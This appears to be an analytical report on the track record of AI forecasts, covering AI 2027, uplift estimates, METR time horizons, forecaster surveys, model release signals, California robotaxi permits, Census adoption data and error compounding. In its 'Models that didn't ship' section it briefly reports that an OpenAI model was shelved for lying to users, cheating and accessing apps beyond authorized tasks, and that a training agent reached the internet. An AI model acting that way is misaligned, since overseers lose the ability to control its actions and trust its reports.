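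The lowest score was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research. Its pace was only 17%, according to a discussion at Second Thoughts, mainly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its experiment in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The authors later concluded that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year, so it may have grown quickly in 2025 and still received a very low score.

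Reviews can grade the same prediction differently even after it has resolved. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that coding agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors compared this with Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the forecast remarkably close, citing scores of 80% for the same model and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The higher scores probably come from settings that use more computing on each problem.

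In July 2026, the authors revised their 65% to "more like 75%", and the following month they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The figure rose partly because they had changed the grading. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and now estimated public and internal uplift separately.

A pace below 100% can still be faster than one of the scenario's authors expected. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, explained that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario reaches that milestone in March 2027. Reaching it in 2030 would require a pace of about 40% at most, so a pace of 65% was faster than Lifland had expected.

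Turning the percentage into a date also requires assuming that the pace stays the same. By the August update's calculation, 75% would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027 and 60% in early 2028. An automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

### Three methods, one date

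The August update estimates the date of an automated coder in three ways, from time horizons, company revenue and uplift. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But he also considered 1.04 a possible lower bound for current uplift, and starting there would take 44 months and move the date to 2030.

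All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admitted that its authors might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

Less than three months later, METR published its report on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They calculated that this speedup put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although they had recently judged overall progress to be behind it.

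All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028. Their simpler calculations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The original model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, and a later date when the runs must also match a smaller speedup in May.

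These methods aren't independent, since most of them extend the same recent acceleration, much of it measured at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before (95% interval). It also reports that staff with access to the best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

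Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but didn't work on this report, discusses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi, who had expected rapid acceleration, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and now treat a possibility as the baseline.

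The AI Futures Project's forecast dates got later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's dates moved earlier again in November. In August, Lifland had said he was glad he trusted his own forecast of 2030 over the old model's December 2028, because the later date looked more accurate. He may no longer think so, but neither date has arrived and the milestones differ slightly.

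### Panels of experts and forecasters

One of the earliest scored contests began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict benchmark scores. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on one of the other benchmarks, which tested whether image models could resist deliberately misleading pictures.

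In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. It later checked the questions that had come due. Both groups had thought AI would probably progress more slowly than it did, though the experts forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

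Forecasts in a newer survey had a more mixed record. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
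| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because high scores would suggest that their models were dangerous. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and some of the strongest models had not been tested on them.

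The revenue forecasts were much further off. The organizers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

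In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's new panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The experts' median was about 3.4 hours, and METR's results had almost reached that by May. Experts could have come closer by extending the trend, in which the horizon doubled every four months. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, that trend reaches 3.4 hours in roughly six months, around August.

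### Why a Metaculus date can move later

The forecasting site Metaculus publishes a combined forecast from predictions that anyone can submit. The combined forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although benchmark scores rose throughout that period.

One reason could be the question's wording. It requires a single system to pass a particular kind of Turing test, a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game within a limited amount of play. The Turing test criterion refers to a prize competition that hasn't taken place since 2019. A forecaster may believe that models already have most of these abilities and still choose a late date, because somebody has to run the tests on one system and publish the results.

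The forecast date also moves later as time passes without the event. If forecasters think the event has a 30% chance of happening in any given year, the median date is always a little under two years away. After a year without the event, that date is a year later, even though nobody has become more pessimistic. The Metaculus date could have moved by up to 11 months in this way between August 2025 and July 2026. A smaller shift could mean that forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about the chance per year.

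So the later date doesn't clearly mean the forecast failed. Until the question resolves, its forecast history shows only how the forecasters' opinions changed, along with the effects of the question's wording and the passage of time.

### Do the misses share a direction?

Most panels and several individual researchers have underestimated technical progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of how much longer horizons are on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, from about 4 times as long to about 20 times. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster says his January forecast for METR's 50% horizon already looked too low by early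 March.

The people who named the earliest dates for AGI made the opposite mistake. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several examples. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, under a definition based on proving theorems. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Musk's prediction was mostly wrong, and the other two were wrong.

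Forecasters have also tended to expect stronger social reactions than they got. Concern about technology rose much less than the 421 respondents predicted, and *AI 2027*'s biggest error by August 2026 was overestimating public attention to AI. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. Similarly, when Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI in 2021, he expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. But his technical forecasts were sometimes too slow. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted.

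Revenue is an exception, since customers spent far more than most forecasters expected. The underestimates of technical progress nearly all come from 2021 to 2026, when the same improvements in training raised many scores together, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. A forecaster who moves every date earlier to correct for them is assuming that the next five years will bring similar surprises.

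### Does a good short-range record carry over?

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected this later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions had little relation to people's estimates of long-run existential risk.

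Forecasters who disagree about long-range timelines may not disagree about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ mainly about what high benchmark scores mean for AGI. A year of questions on which forecasters differ only slightly also can't settle much. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 50%, seeing it happen multiplies the odds in favor of the first by only 1.2.

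Past success can also be misleading. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was unusually good and earned him attention for *AI 2027*. But many people made predictions in 2021, and readers mostly remember the ones that came true. His record therefore deserves some weight, though less than if someone had picked him in advance. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article praising the forecast, is one of his coauthors on *AI 2027*.

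Hit rates are also difficult to compare when forecasters don't state probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the forecasters were careless or chose difficult questions.

Short-range checks are most useful when they test something that the long-range date depends on. Measuring algorithmic progress in 2022 could have exposed the main problem with Cotra's date, and Hobbhahn had already argued that year that she had set the rate too low. The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is another useful test because forecasts of it differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected about 3.4 hours, while a central run of the old *AI 2027* model gave about three work weeks,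 or 120 hours. If the work week in METR's November results is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about four hours. The experts' forecast would then have been slightly too low and the model run's far too high, although the ratio may be different on METR's newest tasks.

The largest claims, such as AGI by 2027, are still unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that made that prediction, and rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. "On track" is a judgment about the future, so it shouldn't count as correct. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* attempts to define that prediction precisely enough to test, and considers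 it unlikely to come true.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* expects that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself at the end of that year. METR's findings already make this harder to defend, although "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher by the same date, so the two forecasts can hardly both be right. But theirs applies only if developers don't deliberately slow down. If developers do slow down and no such researcher appears, the first forecaster can claim success, and Lifland and colleagues can say their forecast was never tested.

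## Can product releases and adoption be forecast from public signals?

Knowing exactly what AI models will be able to do in 2028 wouldn't be enough to predict which ones people will be using. Developers usually decide in private whether to release a model, and customers don't have to tell anyone when they adopt most software. Driverless taxis are an exception, because California requires companies to obtain a series of permits before they can charge passengers.

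### Signals before a release

Outsiders learn most about upcoming models from the companies themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level on the company's risk scale. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later. Forecasters could tell from the warning that OpenAI was already testing the model, but it was as reasonable to predict a delay as an imminent release.

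Developers also test models in public under code names. In late April 2024, an unknown model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI released GPT-4o about two weeks later, after testing a version of it on the site. But the model a developer tests may differ from the one it releases, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 in 2025.

System cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, usually appear on the day of release, too late to help forecast it. Regulators provide few earlier signals, because American developers don't need a license to release a model. Google took part in a voluntary federal program that gives the government access to unreleased models, but it disclosed this when it announced Gemini 4, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

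People bet on release dates in prediction markets, and the prices turn such evidence into a probability. But most traders see the same statements and test entries as everyone else. Nobody seems to have scored a large set of release-date forecasts, so it is hard to say how well any of these signals predicts release dates.

### Models that didn't ship

A company's own plans can lead forecasters to expect a release that is later cancelled or to miss one that is close. Google's chief executive said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026. On September 30, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon instead and said that it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. It gave Argon to selected partners and named no date for public release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general availability 13 days later.

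OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, after internal tests, because of its behavior rather than its abilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

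Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent on hard tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorized actions. If that trade-off is common, some of the biggest advances will also take the longest to release.

Forecasters had only a few days' warning that OpenAI might not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had found a way onto the internet, and the company stopped all tool use by its most capable models. The agent wasn't Astra, but the announcement was a good reason to doubt an October release. The report that OpenAI had shelved Astra came three days later, and many people seem to have learned of the October plan only from it.

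A model's release date can depend on the user and the capability they want. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave the model to selected organizations on September 3 and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, so the launch didn't give subscribers those abilities.

### Why a fixed lag fails

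The simplest release forecast adds a fixed lag to the date training ends. If a developer's last few models came out about three months after training, the next one should too. But this lag comes only from models that were released. A better forecast also allows for the chance that a model is never released, just as a forecast for planned data centers allows for abandoned projects.

Suppose a developer ships 80% of the models it finishes, and 90% of those come out within four months. A newly finished model then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of release within four months and an 80% chance of ever being released. If the developer shipped fewer than half of its finished models, a newly finished model would have no median release date, because it would probably never be released. Outsiders can't measure the share of finished models that ship, since developers rarely announce that they have dropped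 a model.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by asking about a level of ability instead of a product name. "Gemini 3.5 Pro" never came out, but Google released a new top model to the public about three and a half months after the end of June. Names can also be too vague. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* compares Argon with an OpenAI model called GPT-6.1 Sol, so a question about "GPT-6.1" could resolve differently from one about "GPT-6.1 Astra".

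Developers can also use a model internally without releasing it. According to Engadget, Google was already using Argon for quantum computing research and to manage memory in its data centers, where the model had helped free 300 tebibytes. Google needed no permit or customer for this, so outsiders knew about it only because Google told them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such internal use can speed up a developer's research before it releases the model.

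### California's permits for driverless taxis

Companies that want to run driverless taxis in California need approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets a company test cars with a safety driver, then test them without one, and then operate them commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them. The agencies' announcements give the dates of these approvals for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, formerly owned by General Motors.

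| Approval | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| DMV: testing with a safety driver | September 2014 | 2015 |
| DMV: testing without a driver | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| DMV: commercial operation | September 2021, at first with a safety driver | September 2021 |
| CPUC: free driverless rides | November 2022 | June 2021 |
| CPUC: paid driverless rides | August 2023 | June 2022 |

Waymo took 58 months to get from driverless testing to paid driverless rides, and Cruise took about 20. Those times differ by more than three years, so the testing permit didn't closely predict the launch date. It is more useful for ruling out early dates, because a company without one can't be about to sell driverless rides in the state.

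The first permit is weak evidence that a taxi service will follow, since more than 50 companies have held it and most never launched a service. Even permission to operate commercially doesn't always lead to a taxi service. In February 2026, three companies had that permission, but only Waymo could run a large fleet of robotaxis, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). By the time it won approval for paid rides, Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and received seven approvals over nine years.

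Final approvals are much better signals. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the CPUC let Waymo expand to Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026. Waymo was carrying customers in San Diego by mid-November, according to *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

### Promised dates for driverless taxis

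All three of the best-known American robotaxi companies have missed dates that they or their leaders announced in public.

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, now Waymo | 2012: ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | driverless rides for the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Waymo | 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | more than 450,000 paid rides a week in 2026, or about 64,000 a day |
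| Cruise | 2017: commercial service in 2019 | paid driverless rides in June 2022 |
| Tesla | 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | small pilot service in Austin in 2025 |
| Tesla | October 2024: California approval in 2025 | no application by February 2026 |
| Tesla | October 2024: Cybercab production before 2027 | first sales in November 2026 |

When Elon Musk promised paid driverless rides in California by the end of 2025, forecasters already had good reason to doubt it. Tesla held only the first of the permits it needed and had reported no autonomous test miles in the state since 2019. It would have had to pass every remaining stage in about 14 months, while Cruise had needed 20 months just to get from its driverless testing permit to approval for paid rides.

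Musk has often blamed California's regulations, but Tesla did no qualifying tests in 2025 and applied for no further permits. Newsmax reports that proposed rules would require 50,000 test miles before a company could apply to test without a driver. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 25 days. Since the testing would not take long, Tesla's lack of test miles was mainly a sign that it wasn't pursuing approval.

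In July 2025, Tesla started what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with human drivers who use its driver-assistance software. The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* explains that Tesla runs it under the kind of permit that limousine companies use. Checking the type of permit would have kept a forecaster from counting this as a launch based on Tesla's description.

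Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, as promised. Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that the car is already in service in some American cities. Tesla launched it in Austin, where far fewer rules apply than in California, so forecasters had fewer public records to follow beforehand. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal safety regulators opened an investigation one day after the launch.

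### Approvals that didn't last

Even a seemingly strong signal of growth, such as regulatory approval, can be misleading. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. About eleven weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

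Waymo's freeway service has had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began offering passenger rides on California freeways in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 because its cars had entered construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, and on November 11 the DMV barred it from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the order became public on November 17.

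Waymo's first freeway pause lasted about two months, which is a poor guide to the length of the second because Waymo chose when to end the first. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV must be satisfied that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before this pause can end. The agency also noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Potter reports that Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states but still serves all 15 of its metropolitan areas on ordinary streets.

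### Counting cars after the launch

Once a robotaxi service is running, safety records give a rough idea of its size. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026. If both recalls covered most of the fleet, the fleet grew by about 30% in six months, a rate of about 1.7-fold a year. But a recall covers only the vehicles with the fault, so the count is only a minimum for the fleet's size.

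Accident counts are harder to use, because they depend on both how far the cars drive and how safely. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, while Waymo's accident rate per mile fell. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the distance driven there more than tripled. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by November 19.

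Companies such as Waymo and Amazon's Zoox file quarterly trip reports with the CPUC. These reports are more direct records, and they include miles driven, passengers, and cases where a remote worker had to intervene. Tesla's Bay Area service doesn't have to file them because it uses human drivers.

These growth figures can help test new promises. Land Line reports that the truck developer Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. Starting from about 200 trucks, the fleet would have to grow 3.5-fold every year for four years, twice the rate suggested by Waymo's recalls. The comparison is imperfect because trucks differ from taxis and a small fleet can grow faster than a large one, but the plan leaves little room for delay.

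### What a survey of firms can measure

For software, the closest thing to a permit record is a survey by the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks, the bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It publishes the results with a delay of only two weeks, according to Boettcher (2024) in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*.

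Until November 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the share answering yes had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68%, which implies a level of about 9.6%. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3%. Someone who joined the two series would have concluded that adoption had jumped by 80% in a few weeks.

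Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results since then. The share reached about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Because of an executive order, the bureau then changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The drop to 24.2% may have nothing to do with the new wording, since the share had also fallen by 1.4 points in one survey in February.

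Short dips have misled readers before. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing an apparent fall in AI use at companies with at least 250 employees, from about 14% to 12%. When Willison repeated the analysis with the new question, the share at these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The new levels aren't comparable with the old ones, but the rise makes a lasting decline unlikely.

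Detailed results take longer to publish. Between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms which tasks they used AI for, and it announced the answers on May 7, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). A forecaster tracking AI use in bookkeeping would therefore have seen the answers three to six months after firms gave them.

Other measures of adoption give very different levels:

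| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI, Census Bureau, end of 2025 | about 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% |
| Businesses that pay for AI, in data from the payment company Ramp | 46.6% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to their executives | 69% |
| Share of the US labor force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

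These figures could all be correct. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives the weighted figure, which is higher because large firms use AI more. TechInformed reports the figures for workers and for the labor force. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the bureau's old question missed internal work such as finance and customer service, but Ramp's own customers may not be typical.

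Executives apply a very low standard for what counts as using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, who personally use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. At the start of 2026, a forecast that "most firms will use AI by 2028" had therefore already come true by one measure, while by the Census Bureau's measure more than four in five firms still weren't using it.

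### Do firms know what they will adopt?

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which lets researchers compare their forecasts with actual use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, makes this comparison for 2023 to 2026. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected, then it was briefly faster, and later it was close to their expectations. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

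An error of two percentage points is small only if adoption changes by much more than that in six months, and in early 2024 it didn't. According to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), 5.4% of firms used AI that February, and firms' answers implied about 6.6% by early autumn. The Federal Reserve's growth figures imply that the actual share was about 5.7%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

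By 2026, firms' expectations had become more useful for forecasting. Between November 2025 and January 2026, about 18% of firms used AI, and the expected share six months later was 22%. The share using AI averaged 21.1% across the six surveys from mid-May to late July 2026, so the expectation was about one point too high. A forecast of no change would have been more than three points too low.

As AI use grew faster, businesses' expectations soon proved too low. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use passed 23% in late August and was 25% at the start of November. The October change in the survey's wording could explain part of the difference, but use had already reached 24.6% before then.

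### ChatGPT's billionth weekly user

User counts are even harder to check, because outsiders usually see only the numbers that a company chooses to announce. OpenAI reportedly planned for ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about seven months late.

OpenAI's target was reasonable given the trend. The company reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October. At that rate, it would have grown another 25%, to one billion, in about two and a half months, by December. The growth actually took nearly ten months. Both the company's target and a simple extrapolation were wrong, and outsiders had no independent count that could have revealed the slowdown early.

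Although the user target was missed, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost twice what the forecasters in the AI Digest survey had expected for the end of 2025. A product can gain users slowly while existing customers pay more, so a forecaster should avoid predicting revenue from user numbers, or the reverse.

### Which records come early enough?

The most useful records cover steps that a company must complete before it can operate and that regulators make public at the time. California's permits for driverless taxis are an example. They gave years of notice for Waymo and showed Tesla's lack of progress before its promised date. Recalls and crash reports are also public, but they come too late to predict a launch because the cars are already on the road.

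A rule change can also be an early signal when a whole industry needs it. Land Line reports that Aurora announced its plans after federal regulators allowed driverless trucks to use cab-mounted warning lights when stopped beside a highway. The usual rules require a driver to get out and place warning devices on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. The exemption removed an obstacle for every developer of driverless trucks, but it didn't show how many trucks anyone would build.

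Most office software needs no permission, so a forecaster has to rely on what buyers say they will do. This has worked at least once. In August 2024, the share of American firms that expected to use AI began to rise while actual use continued on its old trend. EIG, a think tank, found that use started to grow faster at the beginning of 2025. Anyone who had noticed the change in expectations had several months' warning. This change would have been much harder to spot in a single industry, where sampling error is typically 1 to 3 percentage points, as large as many of the changes a forecaster would look for.

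## How do errors compound along the chain?

To predict when customers will use a new kind of AI, a forecaster has to estimate something at every stage of the chain, and each estimate can be wrong. The size of the final error depends on whether they multiply the estimates, add up delays, extend a growth rate or combine probabilities.

Researchers have measured only some of the inputs to these calculations. The others are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic.

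| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a site's IT power | factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | measured (Epoch AI, on its own estimates) |
| Error in the share of a site used for training | factor of 2, 80% of the time | stipulated |
| Error in algorithmic efficiency | factor of 3, 80% of the time | stipulated |
| Chance that each of five parts arrives on time | 80% | stipulated |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 89 or 196 days | measured (METR) |
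| Chance that each of six steps succeeds | 80% | stipulated |

### Errors that multiply

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much computing will go into a company's next model. She expects the company's largest site to have 1 million H100-equivalents, the main training run to use 30% of the site, and the methods to be three times as efficient as today's.

Effective capacity = site capacity × share used for training × algorithmic efficiency

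Her estimate is 900,000 H100-equivalents at today's efficiency. If all three inputs are too high by the factors in the table, the estimate is too high by 1.4 × 2 × 3 = 8.4. That is the right error factor if the errors are fully correlated, so that one large error always comes with the others. If they are independent, they partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine through their squares:

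ln(combined factor) = √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = √(0.113 + 0.480 + 1.207) = 1.342

Combined factor = e^1.342 = 3.8

This assumes the errors are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The forecaster's 80% range is then about 240,000 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. If the errors were fully correlated, the range would be about 107,000 to 7.6 million.

The largest error, in algorithmic efficiency, dominates the total, contributing 1.207 of the 1.800 under the square root, or two thirds. Reducing that error from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2 would lower the combined factor from 3.8 to 2.8. Learning the site's capacity exactly would lower it only to 3.7. Better satellite images would therefore hardly improve this forecast, although they would help someone who only wants to know how much power the site can draw. The factor of 1.4 for site capacity leaves out the guess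 about which chips are inside.

Real errors are usually partly correlated. For example, a forecaster who is too optimistic about AI may guess high on every input. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor is 5.9.

A several-fold error in effective compute can cause only a modest error in a date. At the measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, a 3.8-fold error shifts the date by about seven months and an 8.4-fold error by about 11. At the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra assumed, the same errors would shift it by about 13 and 20 months.

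### Delays in sequence and in parallel

When one stage has to wait for another, their delays add up. If chips arrive one month late on average, installation takes two months longer than planned and training takes three months longer, the model will be six months late on average. A common cause of the delays affects how much the total varies, but not its average. If each delay has a standard deviation of two months, the total's standard deviation is about 3.5 months when the delays are independent and six months when they are fully correlated.

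Other parts of a project proceed in parallel. A data center needs a building, cooling, a power supply, chips and a network, and it can't open until all five are ready. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that the site opens on time is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To raise that to 80%, each part would need about a 96% chance of being ready on time.

Averaging the delays of the parts would badly underestimate the delay of the whole site. Suppose a site needs five parts, and each has an independent 20% chance of being three months late. The average delay of a part is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months, but the chance that at least one part is late is 67%, so the average delay of the site is 0.67 × 3, or about 2 months. Finishing four parts early wouldn't help if the fifth were late. At Oracle's campus in New Mexico, for example, construction of the buildings has continued while the gas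 pipeline has fallen behind.

If a site needs five parts and each has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the site has a 33% chance of opening on time when the delays are independent. That chance rises to 80% if one contractor supplies all five parts and delivers them either all on time or all late. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too pessimistic about a group of parallel tasks, although the same mistake leads to too much confidence in a product of estimates.

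### Why the average overrun misleads

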